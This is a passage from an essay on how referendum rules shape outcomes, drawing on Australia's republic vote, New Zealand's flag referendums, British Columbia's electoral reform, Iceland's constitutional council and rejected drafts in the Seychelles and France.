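| Republicans who trust parliament | 30 | Appointed president | Elected president | Monarchy |
| Republicans who want an election but would settle | 15 | Elected president | Appointed president | Monarchy |
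| Republicans who insist on an election | 20 | Elected president | Monarchy | Appointed president |

Of the 100 voters, 65 want some kind of republic, but the monarchy beats an appointed president by 55 votes to 45. An elected president would beat the monarchy by 65 to 35 but lose to an appointed president by the same margin. These preferences form a majority cycle, so whoever chooses which republican model faces the monarchy decides whether the monarchy survives.

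Opinion polls at the time suggested that republicans who wanted an elected president and those who wanted an appointed one together outnumbered monarchists. It is less certain that an elected president would have won, since there was never a campaign on that model and some who wanted an appointed president might have preferred the monarchy to an elected president. Voters preferred the monarchy to one particular republic, but the result kept the whole question off the ballot for decades.

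New Zealand let voters choose which design would compete with the existing flag. In 2015 a government-appointed panel cut more than 10,000 submitted designs to four. Three showed a silver fern, which the prime minister favoured, and two of those were the same design in different colours. After tens of thousands of people signed a petition for a design called Red Peak, parliament changed the law to add it as a fifth.

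Voters ranked the five flag designs by postal ballot that December. The red, white and blue fern led on first preferences, with 41.6% to 40.2% for the black, white and blue one. Officials eliminated the last-placed design in each round and passed its votes to each voter's next choice, and the black, white and blue fern won by 50.6% to 49.4%. Red Peak got under 9% of first preferences. Public pressure had widened the choice but did not change the result, and the ranked ballot kept the two similar ferns from splitting their support.

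Voters could not choose the existing flag in the first round of New Zealand's referendum, and nearly a tenth of the ballots were invalid, some of them probably in protest. In March 2016 the existing flag beat the winning fern design by 56.7% to 43.3%. This final vote let people keep the existing flag if they preferred it to anything the panel had offered. The result was also easier to interpret than Australia's, because voters had picked the strongest challenger themselves, though from only five designs.

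### Majorities that did not decide

British Columbia's voting reform won a majority in 77 of 79 districts, when it needed 48, but got 57.7% of the province-wide vote, short of the required 60%. (Some accounts give 57.3%, but 57.7% is the final official count.) The governing side had set the 60% threshold, and the reversion was the system under which it had won office. A convener can let citizens draft freely and still protect a reversion it likes by raising the threshold.

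The government put the same reform to voters again in 2009, with the same threshold, and only 39% chose it. The assembly had disbanded in 2004, so the people who wrote the proposal could not revise it in response to the first vote.

After the financial collapse of 2008, voters in Iceland elected 25 citizens from more than 500 candidates to write a constitution. The Supreme Court annulled the election over flaws in how officials ran it, and parliament appointed almost all the same people to a Constitutional Council. The council published its drafts online as it worked, took public comments, and unanimously adopted 114 articles in July 2011.

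The advisory vote of October 2012 had six questions. About two thirds of voters wanted the council's text to be the basis of a new constitution. The other five questions covered particular points. More than 80% wanted natural resources that were not privately owned to become national property, and 57% wanted a clause on the national church, which the council had largely left to ordinary law. Parliament learned much more from these answers than it would have from a single yes, including one point on which voters seemed to want the text changed.

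Iceland's parliament did not adopt the proposed constitution. Changing the constitution requires the approval of two successive parliaments, with an election between them. The bill never reached a final vote before the election of April 2013, and the parties that won then shelved it. The later check that mattered was parliament, where some members had a stake in the existing rules. Two thirds of voters had also asked for votes to carry equal weight across the country, which would have taken seats from the over-represented rural districts.

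### When a rejection changes the next draft

The Seychelles is the clearest case of voters getting a better constitution by rejecting a draft. In 1992 the party of President Albert René, until then the only legal party, won 15 of the 23 seats on a commission to write a constitution. Its draft tied more than a third of the seats in the legislature to the presidential vote, which critics said would guarantee the president a majority. The main opposition party campaigned against the draft, which won a majority but not the 60% it needed.

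According to Elkins and colleagues, the opposition party then joined the commission, which held its sessions on live television and let interest groups submit proposals. The new draft removed the link between the presidential vote and the seats. Both parties supported it, and more than 70% of voters approved it in June 1993.

In 1946, French voters similarly rejected a constitution with a single-chamber parliament, which two parties of the left had written. They then elected a new assembly, in which the left was weaker, and in October ratified its text, which provided for two chambers. In Australia in 1898, the draft of the federal constitution won a majority but fell short of the number of yes votes that New South Wales required. The colonial premiers then agreed to changes, including a promise to put the capital in that colony, and the revised text passed. In New South Wales and the Seychelles,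 requiring more than a simple majority gave a dissatisfied minority the power to bargain for a better text.

In all three cases, somebody still had the authority to redraft, the drafters wanted a new constitution more than they wanted to keep the old arrangements, and the people who had objected gained a larger say in the writing. In British Columbia, nobody had the authority to redraft. In Chile, the objectors gained so much influence over the writing that they no longer needed the other side's agreement. After Uruguay's voters rejected the military government's constitution in 1980, the regime introduced some of the changes anyway, so rejecting the text did not guarantee that the old arrangements would stay in place.

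A convener can set these conditions before the vote by keeping the drafting body in place, promising opponents seats on it if the text is rejected, and adding a few non-binding questions about separate clauses to the ballot, as Iceland did. The opponents should get too few seats to write the next text alone. More first drafts may then fail, because voters can hold out for a better one, but that risk gives the drafter a reason to start with a more moderate text.
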